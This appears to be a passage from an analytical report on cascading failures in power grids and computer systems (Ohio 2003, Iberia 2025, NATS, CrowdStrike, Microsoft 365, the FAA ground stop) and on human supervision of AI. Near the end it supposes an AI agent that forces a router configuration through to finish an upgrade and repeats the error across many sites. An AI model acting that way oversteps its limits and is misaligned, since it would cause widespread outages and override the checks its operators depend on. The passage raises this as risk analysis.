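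Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail of the blackout size distribution is. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports that methods focused on the largest blackouts point to a finite average. It attributes the pattern to city sizes, because a blackout that cuts off a big city is big however the failure spread. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the formula for a heavy tail fitted only the largest 8–17% of events, depending on the measure. Storms caused many of the costliest events in the US data, which shows that heavy tails can arise without a cascade.

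There is also no agreed cause. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues discuss two main candidates in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023). In the first, growing demand uses up spare capacity until the grid is close to a critical point, where small failures can become large. In the second, engineers protect the grid efficiently against common faults but leave it exposed to rare ones. AI could contribute to the first by letting operators run lines closer to their limits, and to the second by learning mostly from common faults.

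A few years without a major blackout are weak evidence of safety. If a blackout has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 60% chance of a decade without one. Suppose an AI tool saves a utility $20 million a year in ordinary outages but raises the yearly chance of a $5 billion blackout from 0.5% to 1%. The extra risk costs an average of $25 million a year, so the tool does more harm than good. Yet the chance of a decade without such a blackout falls only from 95% to 90%, so the utility would most likely see just the $200 million in savings.

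Near misses are more informative than large blackouts because there are more of them. If a utility records how many failures followed each small failure, and how close each came to overloading something else, it can see its margin shrinking before a large blackout.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 14:14 the alarm program in its control room stalled while processing an event. It stopped producing alarms, and new data piled up. Nothing warned the operators that the program had failed, so the lack of alarms made the grid appear normal.

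At 14:41 the server running the program failed. A backup took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, because the transfer had carried the fault to the backup. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

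The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the region's grid, also could not fully monitor it. At 12:15, its software for working out the state of the grid gave a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to investigate, fixed the problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. A second line with the wrong status then caused further failures, and the software was not fully working again until 16:04.

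Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing its main lines into the Cleveland area:

| Line | Time of failure | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| Sammis–Star | 16:05 | About 120% | A relay mistook the overload for a short circuit |

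The first three lines failed while loaded within their limits, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper failed, the load on Star–South Canton rose from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, which was still below its emergency rating. Smaller lines then overloaded, sagged and failed too.

FirstEnergy's operators received many warnings by telephone. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 14:32 about a brief failure on a line the two companies shared, but the operators had no alarm for it and did not follow up. At 15:42 one of them finally told the technicians that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

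By then, no single repair would have been enough, but the investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could still have averted the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed. The company had no automatic scheme to do this, and nobody tried to do it by hand.

After Sammis–Star failed, the cascade took about seven minutes. Power surged around Lake Erie, and relays on many lines reacted to the high current and low voltage as if they were short circuits. More than 508 generating units shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, and some areas had no power for four days. The cascade stopped where the surges had weakened with distance, where denser networks could absorb them, and where areas cut off from the rest of the grid happened to have enough generation.

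The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put US losses at $4 billion to $10 billion. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. That is fair, since FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees and set up a warning for when the alarm program failed. But the program's failure explains why the operators did so little for more than an hour.

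### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Ohio, overloaded lines and low voltage caused the collapse. In Spain, some lines carried too little power, and the voltage rose too high. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

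The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, found no single root cause. Voltages had been moving noticeably since 10:30 that morning. Later, power began to oscillate across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, but their measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage.

Several protections against high voltage were weak:

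- Operators had to connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.
- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant made 300 MW and absorbed 60 units, then cutting its output to 100 MW would reduce this to 20 units, even if the grid needed more.
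- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required, and faced no financial penalty for it.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with Portugal's 420. This left little room below the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected around Granada. Once disconnected, they no longer absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. Many rooftop solar panels also switched off, so homes drew more power from the main grid, which reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage again.

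By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, 24 seconds after the first loss. Automatic schemes cut off customers to match the falling supply, as they should when frequency drops. Cutting off customers would have contained the Ohio blackout, but it could not stop the collapse in Spain, which was driven by high voltage. It can even make high voltage worse, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power.

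Digital Substation, a trade publication, reported that in the Iberian blackout Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reported that investigators had struggled to get good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, and that some information was still missing when they published their first report.

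### What AI could have changed

AI caused neither blackout. FirstEnergy's alarm program was conventional software, and ENTSO-E's panel traced the Iberian collapse to voltage control, protection settings and the behaviour of generators. But today's AI tools could be used at most of the steps in both sequences of events. They could make a cascade worse by causing failures to follow one another too fast for people to act, by making more components depend on each other, or by leaving staff unable to see what is happening.

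| Step | AI use that could make it worse | AI use that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio: trees grow near lines | Blindness: a model ranks tree-cutting by past faults | A model measures clearances from aerial images |
| Ohio: alarms stop | Blindness: an assistant reports a quiet grid because it receives no alarms | A separate monitor compares alarms with live measurements |
| Ohio: load shifts between lines | Coupling: neighbouring utilities' agents all use the same outdated grid map | An adviser calculates how much demand to disconnect |
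| Ohio: relays disconnect lines | Speed: closed-loop controllers add more switching | A model searches for dangerous relay settings months ahead |
| Spain: voltage moves all morning | Coupling: trading software changes many solar farms' output at once | A forecast prompts staff to connect reactors earlier |
| Spain: generators disconnect | Speed: a controller cuts off customers and raises the voltage | A fast controller absorbs reactive power, though this needs no AI |

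The tree example is realistic. None of the three lines that hit trees had a known sustained outage caused by a tree between 2001 and the blackout, so a model trained on those records would probably have ranked them as low priorities. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the flights did not reliably show how close the trees were. Measuring the distance from images is a narrower task, and staff can check a sample of the results on the ground.

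AI advice would have had its best chance of helping in Ohio, where an hour passed between the failure of the first line and that of the Sammis–Star line. That is enough time for a person to consider a recommendation. The tool would have had to run separately from the servers that failed, or it might have gone down with them. FirstEnergy's operators would also have had to believe it, and they had already discounted reports from neighbours because their own screens showed nothing wrong.

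Even an operator who believed the warning might have hesitated to disconnect 1,500 MW, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon. If the harm is proportional to the megawatts lost and each outage lasts equally long, disconnecting 1,500 MW to prevent the loss of 61,800 MW is worthwhile when the chance of the larger blackout is above 2.4%. A model could make this comparison quickly, but its estimate of such a small chance would depend on events that rarely appear in its training data.

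The trading example in the table is based on what happened in Spain, where ENTSO-E found that fast changes in the output of fixed-ratio generators caused fast changes in voltage, sometimes comparable to those from switching equipment on or off. If hundreds of solar farms used the same AI model to respond to prices, they could all reduce output in the same minute, and the voltage would jump even if no equipment failed.

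A voltage forecast could have helped during the two hours before the Iberian collapse. But this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe, so a model trained only on past blackouts would have had no example to learn from. A simulation based on the grid's physics would not have needed one if it contained the generators' real protection settings, many of which did not match the requirements or the grid's needs.

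Nobody could have reviewed an AI's recommendation in the last 24 seconds, so any AI used then would have had to work as closed-loop control, acting without human approval. It would also have had to outperform a much simpler automatic controller that absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises. ENTSO-E considers its recommended remedies, including better voltage control by generators, already technically feasible.

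## Four large computer outages, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, four computer failures disrupted services throughout one or more countries. None is known to have involved a faulty AI model, but they are useful for judging AI because they show how one software fault can get past tests and backups that should have stopped it. Investigators have published detailed accounts of the British and CrowdStrike failures, but the accounts of the two from November 2026 are preliminary.

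### British air traffic control, 28 August 2023

NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. A program converts each plan into the form that controllers' systems need. On the August bank holiday in 2023, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. The route passed through two points abbreviated to DVL, one at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France.

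NATS's investigation found that the program failed in these steps:

1. The plan came in two versions, the airline's original and a longer list to which Eurocontrol had added intermediate points. The program used the longer list to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace.
2. It looked for both points in the original so that it could copy out the British part of the route. The exit point was missing, which is normal, so the program looked for the points that came after it.
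3. One of these was DVL, meaning Deauville. The original also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake, which the flight would pass long before Britain.
4. The flight therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The program shut down, as its designers intended, to avoid giving controllers wrong data.
5. The backup ran the same program, received the same plan and shut down too. Both were out of action within 20 seconds.

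This combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans the program had handled since 2018. NATS had about four hours of flight data stored, so controllers could work normally at first. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of several hundred.

Two delays may have kept staff from fixing the fault within four hours. An independent review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority found that the on-call engineer could not solve the problem from home and took about 90 minutes to reach the site. Staff did not ask the program's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. Automatic processing resumed that afternoon and NATS lifted its restrictions at about 6 p.m., but aircraft and crews were out of place for days. The review estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and cost £75 million to £100 million.

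### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software monitors business computers for attacks. The company often sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. From February 2024, one part of the software was designed to receive 21 pieces of information from another part that supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm until 19 July, when CrowdStrike sent out a file that used the missing item. The software read beyond the memory set aside for the data, and Windows crashed.

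CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the file because it was also built on the assumption that all 21 items would arrive. The company released new versions of its software in stages but sent these files to all customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft.

Even after the file was withdrawn, many of those computers crashed again on restarting, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for an encrypted disk. About 99% of the computers were back online by 29 July. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

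Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its main US rivals. It cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and lost about $500 million. Delta said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each took 15 minutes, 500 technicians could have reset them all in 20 hours, so the repairs alone probably don't explain the delay. The crew-tracking software also had to process a huge backlog of changes once it was running again. Delta blamed and sued CrowdStrike, while Microsoft suggested that Delta had failed to modernise its systems. Both may be partly right, since CrowdStrike caused the crashes and Delta's systems affected how long the disruption lasted.

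### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

On 12 November, an outage of Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and the meeting and messaging program Teams, affected users in 74 countries. Microsoft traced it to a July update for its gateway servers, which direct traffic to these services (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

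The defect involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared part of a program while other tasks wait. A server with more processor cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them may end up waiting for the same lock. Performance engineers often estimate the effect with a formula devised by Neil Gunther. It gives the amount of work that *N* cores do, relative to one core:

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

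Here *a* reflects time spent waiting and *b* the effort of coordinating the cores. With hypothetical values of 0.02 for *a* and 0.001 for *b*, 16 cores do 10.4 times as much work as one core, and 64 cores do only 10.2 times as much. A test on the 16-core machine would reveal little about this problem. Microsoft had tested mainly on machines with fewer cores, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

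Two other conditions exposed the defect. An unrelated problem the day before had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity out of service, which increased the load on each remaining server by about 16%. Then Teams switched its traffic to the same gateway, which also carries email. If Teams added a hypothetical 30% to the total traffic, each working server would carry 51% more than usual.

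When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to a working server, which then hit the same defect. The overloaded servers in the previous section followed the same pattern, but they did not all share a defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If only a fifth of the servers were working under the same hypothetical traffic, each would have faced 6.5 times its normal load.

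Restarting servers did not help at first, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Microsoft said its automatic recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. Its usual methods could not quickly undo the July update because the update was months old, so engineers had to write a new one that restored the earlier behaviour.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

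The next day, the FAA stopped most departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. The technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that the restriction took effect at about 3:54 and ended at 8:15.

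The FAA's network carries radar data and radio communications. Part of it uses time-division multiplexing, an old method that gives each connection fixed time slots on a shared line. That afternoon, about 1,000 connection attempts reached the network every four to five seconds. Modern equipment should easily handle this rate of 200 to 250 a second, but it destabilised the old equipment. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the connection attempts disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports, and that the disruption spread to several facilities that control traffic near airports.

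The problem at times affected the centres' backup lines as well as their primary ones, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Some radar and radio kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Airlines had diverted at least 827 flights by 7:05 p.m.

Investigators found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices at once, on the routers at both sites and on about 60 similar routers elsewhere.

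Airlines needed much longer to recover. They cancelled more than 18,000 US departures and delayed nearly 28,000 between 13 and 15 November, according to a Reuters count cited in Wang's *美国四大航司因停飞事件损失逾3亿美元* (2026). American Airlines was still cancelling 22% of its flights on the third day. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that 1.5 million passengers were affected. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that the four largest US airlines could lose $345 million or more, according to Vasile's *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said total losses might run to billions, a figure that would strengthen his request for $50 billion to modernise the system.

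### Competing explanations for the ground stop

L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made it worse. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, blamed a bad installation at El Dorado. He told Congress on 1 December that technicians had failed to install the device on 21 October. At the second attempt, on 13 November, a fault in the fibre line again prevented the device from configuring itself properly, but the technician "ultimately forced it through". Bedford said this set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

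These explanations could both be true, because the installation could have triggered a latent incompatibility. But they place the responsibility differently. L3Harris emphasised years of testing and a problem between products that it did not make. Bedford emphasised the technician's decision, although he also admitted there was a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment.

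A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned, so a bad installation at El Dorado does not explain everything. Nor does a simple incompatibility, since 68 similar devices had caused no problems, according to the government (Burke 2026, in *L3Harris Technologies*). Some further condition, such as the faulty fibre line, was probably necessary.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, said the device was not a router and worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer for a software change, but HPE says it is not that manufacturer. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, recalls a similar failure in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router, delaying 820 flights.

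Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network inadequately, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He also said the FAA should have supervised the company much better. His department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including whether it had misrepresented its testing. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and denied Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

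A contractor can do almost every installation correctly and still leave a considerable national risk. L3Harris points out that it has converted thousands of sites from copper to fibre, largely without interruption. Bedford said the FAA had completed 3,700 conversions and had 1,500 to go. If one conversion in 3,700 causes a nationwide failure, the chance of at least one more in the remaining 1,500 is about 33%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single failure, and the FAA has since taken precautions.

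Officials ruled out SMART, the AI tool that recommends changes to flight times and routes, as a cause. "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened," Duffy said on the evening of the ground stop. He did not yet have a full diagnosis, but he based his answer on SMART not being connected to the systems that process radar data for controllers. L3Harris, HPE and the FAA later gave explanations that do not involve AI either, although each has an interest in shifting the blame. At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson still called for proper testing of SMART, according to *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026).

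### What the four failures have in common

The costs in the table are not comparable, because they cover different groups of losers.

| | Britain, 2023 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Microsoft 365, 2026 | FAA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defect | Program confused two places with the same abbreviation | Software expected 21 items and received 20 | Tasks blocked one another under heavy load | Router incompatibility or network design flaw |
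| Trigger | One valid flight plan | A file that used the missing item | Extra traffic while 14% of capacity was out | Forced installation on a faulty line |
| Spread | Backup received the same plan | File went to all customers at once | Traffic moved to servers with the same defect | Messages flooded a shared network |
| Fallback | Stored data, then manual entry | Manual repair of each computer | Healthy servers, until they failed too | Fewer flights, using the radar and radio that still worked |
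| Recovery | Same day for the system, days for airlines | 99% of computers within ten days | Delayed until engineers wrote new code | Under five hours for the network, days for airlines |
| Estimated cost | £75–100 million | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Unclear | $345 million or more for four airlines |

Britain and Microsoft had spare computers with the same defect as the ones they replaced. Such backups protect well against a broken power supply but hardly at all against bad input or faulty code. The FAA's backup lines were also vulnerable to the flood. In the earlier formula for common causes, β was close to 1 for each of these faults, though it may have been low for ordinary equipment failures.

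Tests missed the defects partly because they covered each condition separately or left out the combination that triggered the failure. A large operator should expect three elements to coincide sometimes, although Bedford made this sound extraordinary. If three independent conditions are each present on 5% of days, all three coincide on one day in 8,000, or about once in 22 years. An organisation with 1,000 such systems would see this about every eight days. Operators also cannot test every combination, because 30 possible conditions give 4,060 groups of three.

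Automatic responses made all four failures larger. Moving traffic away from a broken server normally keeps a service running, and sending security files to every customer within minutes normally protects them from new attacks. But these responses make matters worse if the traffic's destination has the same defect or the files are faulty. In Britain, the automatic switch to the backup added only a few seconds to the failure, but it left NATS without a working backup.

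Finding the fault also took longer than removing its immediate cause. Blocking two sites stabilised the FAA's network, but by then the ground stop had lasted hours. After the repairs, airlines still had crews and aircraft in the wrong cities, and Microsoft's restarted servers had a backlog of requests to process. An operator's estimate of recovery time should therefore include clearing the backlog as well as making the repair.

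### Where AI could occupy the same position

An AI model could do the job of Britain's flight-plan program. It might work out from the geography that DVL must mean Deauville, but it might also produce a wrong route that looks too plausible to question. A second copy would probably misread the same plan.

CrowdStrike's product already includes machine-learning models, although the faulty file was not one of them. A supplier could distribute a new model or its data as quickly as CrowdStrike distributed that file, and Cloudflare's bot detector failed in a similar way in November 2025. At Microsoft, a learned controller could direct traffic. If its training rewarded fast responses and never included a general collapse, it too would move traffic to the servers that still seemed healthy.

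At the FAA, an AI agent could install and configure the routers. An agent told to finish the upgrade might force a configuration through, as the technician did, and it could repeat the mistake at dozens of sites in one afternoon. AI could also help by spotting unusual traffic sooner, though a simple alarm on the number of connection attempts might work as well, since two sites were sending far more than usual.

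### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In February 2026 the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast concerns cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical equipment, so a fault in a benefits agency's software would not count even if it harmed many people.

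Gartner analyst Wam Voster said the next great failure might come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". The four outages support this, since all of them came from ordinary software or configuration faults rather than attacks, but they are not evidence for the part of his prediction about AI.

Gartner's own example is weaker. It says modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, and describes a hypothetical model that mistakes demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. But grid operators use AI mostly for forecasts and advice. To cause such an outage, a model would need a kind of closed-loop control that no large grid operator is publicly known to have given to a learned model.

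In the announcement, Gartner gives no probability and does not explain its method. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades scoring experts' predictions, has long objected to forecasts too vague to score, and this one has several of the faults he describes. Gartner does not define how much of a country's infrastructure must stop, or for how long. "By 2028" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. If no such shutdown happens, nobody could tell whether Gartner had been reasonable or badly overconfident, because it gave no probability. Gartner also sells advice to the security managers it addressed in its recommendations, so it benefits if they are worried.

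A rough calculation can at least show what the forecast requires. G20 countries have had at least six nationwide failures since the start of 2022. They include the Rogers telephone and internet outage in Canada, Brazil's blackout of August 2023, the Optus telephone outage in Australia, Britain's air traffic failure, and US ground stops in January 2023 and November 2026. The list is incomplete, so suppose there are two a year, and that misconfigured AI causes a share *q* of them. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one caused by AI within *T* years is

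1 − e^(−2qT)

| Share caused by misconfigured AI | Chance in the 13 months to the start of 2028 | Chance in the 25 months to the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 35% | 57% |

Investigators have not attributed any of the six listed failures to AI. This is weak evidence about *q*, because even if AI caused one in five such failures, there would be a 26% chance that a set of six contained none caused by AI. The past is also a poor guide if operators are quickly giving AI more control. But because closed-loop AI still seems rare in national infrastructure, the top two rows are more plausible than the bottom one. Gartner's event is therefore possible but unlikely by either deadline, unless deployment speeds up sharply.

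### What incident databases can show

Incident databases mostly lack the data needed for a better estimate of *q*. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm in which someone has implicated an AI system. It leaves out most ordinary outages, so nobody can use it to calculate the share that AI caused. It also depends largely on news coverage, so a chatbot's offensive answer may be easier to find there than a forecasting error that a utility corrected privately. The OECD's incident monitor has a similar problem because it selects events from the news automatically.

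Official outage records cover ordinary failures better but may not show whether AI was involved. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, collects reports of large telecommunications incidents from national regulators. It attributed 59% of the 2021 incidents to system failures, 23% to human error and most of the rest to natural events or malicious acts, with no separate category for AI. A bad decision by a machine-learning system that controls network traffic would probably count as a system failure, and an engineer's mistake in setting up a model as human error.

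An official database could measure how often AI causes major outages only if investigators checked for AI's role in every one, including those in which nobody suspects it. They would also need to distinguish a model that made the damaging decision from one that wrote the faulty code or found the flaw that prompted a patch. Gartner's forecast appears to cover only the first case. Without such records, the shutdown of a national service by a misconfigured model might be officially attributed to a "software fault".

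## Human supervision and working without the system

Staff can reduce exposure to an AI failure by catching bad outputs before they take effect and by keeping the service going when the AI is unusable. To catch an error, a supervisor has to notice it, understand what is wrong, and have the time to act and the authority to overrule the system. To keep the service going, they also have to know how to do the task themselves. If each of these five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59% of the time.

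### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, gives the classic explanation of why automation makes supervision harder. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone must also notice when the alarms fail. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took more than an hour to notice that theirs had failed. Air traffic controllers have similar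 lapses. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of research on controllers' attention, reports that controllers respond more slowly when automation handles the routine work.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a pump controller may make up for a growing leak by pumping harder, so the pressure looks normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

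Operators need time to understand a fault. In the manually run plants Bainbridge describes, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such preparation. She argued that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, and that the plant should not be built if that response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

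If a computer does the job because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person, the supervisor cannot check its reasoning as it works and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of supervision "an impossible task". Supervising a learned model is even harder because it has no written rules to read.

Incentives can discourage staff from using their authority to reject an AI system's recommendation. In a benefits office that measures staff by the number of cases they close, approving a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it means more work and perhaps an argument with a manager.

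### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because an algorithm produced it. One recent experiment found signs of both in the same people.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit groups in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that some caseworkers had a poor chatbot and others a perfect one.

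| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but they supervised it poorly. On easy questions, which most caseworkers got right alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. They also rejected many correct suggestions, so those with the best chatbots scored about 20 points lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

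Caseworkers spent about as long on each question with a suggestion as without one (37 seconds against 38), so they probably did little extra checking. But the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. At work they could consult the policy manual and might catch more errors. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot that inspired the experiment tended to decline during a 14-week trial in real offices.

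Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, but rarer errors may be even harder to catch.

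Officials do not simply defer to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants had to weigh a prediction of a teacher's performance against evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

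In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A reviewer who behaves like this will correct errors for some groups and let them through for others. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. People trusted the algorithm no more than the expert, but they may have trusted both too much, so the comparison doesn't show that they checked the algorithm well.

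The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They may have done better than people in many laboratory experiments because they had other information about each family and a strong reason to care about the result.

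People who override a model's recommendation can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so an agency that counts every override as an error caught will overestimate how well its reviewers perform. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in criminal courts, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and that a subset of judges in another study outperformed the algorithm. But it also describes a laboratory study in which people with algorithmic advice did better than people without it but significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

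### Operators in a simulated control room

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half received recommendations from an AI system. This group reacted faster, had fewer alarms and followed the written procedures more accurately. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, but the group without AI stabilised the overall system better.

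Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked mainly at its suggestion and less at the procedure, which may explain this result. In questionnaires, they also appeared less aware of the plant's condition, but this evidence is weak because the paper's abstract says the opposite. Abbas and colleagues also cite an experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system for nuclear operators cut both errors and decision time by 25%, so the tool's quality and design matter.

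Most of this research applies more to beginners than to experienced operators. The 92 participants in a related experiment, *Managing the unexpected* (2025), had an average age of 25.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected operators to lose fine control without practice. Someone who has only watched an automated process for years may push it too far one way, then too far the other, and be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. She worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire them.

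Tests of pilots partly support her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues studied 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A grid operator might similarly remember how to switch a line but struggle to work out which line to switch.

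Skills may also fade quickly. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced AI for some examinations. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The patients were different and the doctors' workload may have changed, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

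People can also learn an AI's mistakes. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants sorted images of cells by colour, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Participants with the AI misclassified 32–35% of those images, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. In the next phase, the error rate on those images was 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning about its errors, 15% for those who had been warned, and 6% for those who had never had AI help. Staff who switch to manual work after a faulty model fails could therefore repeat some of its errors.

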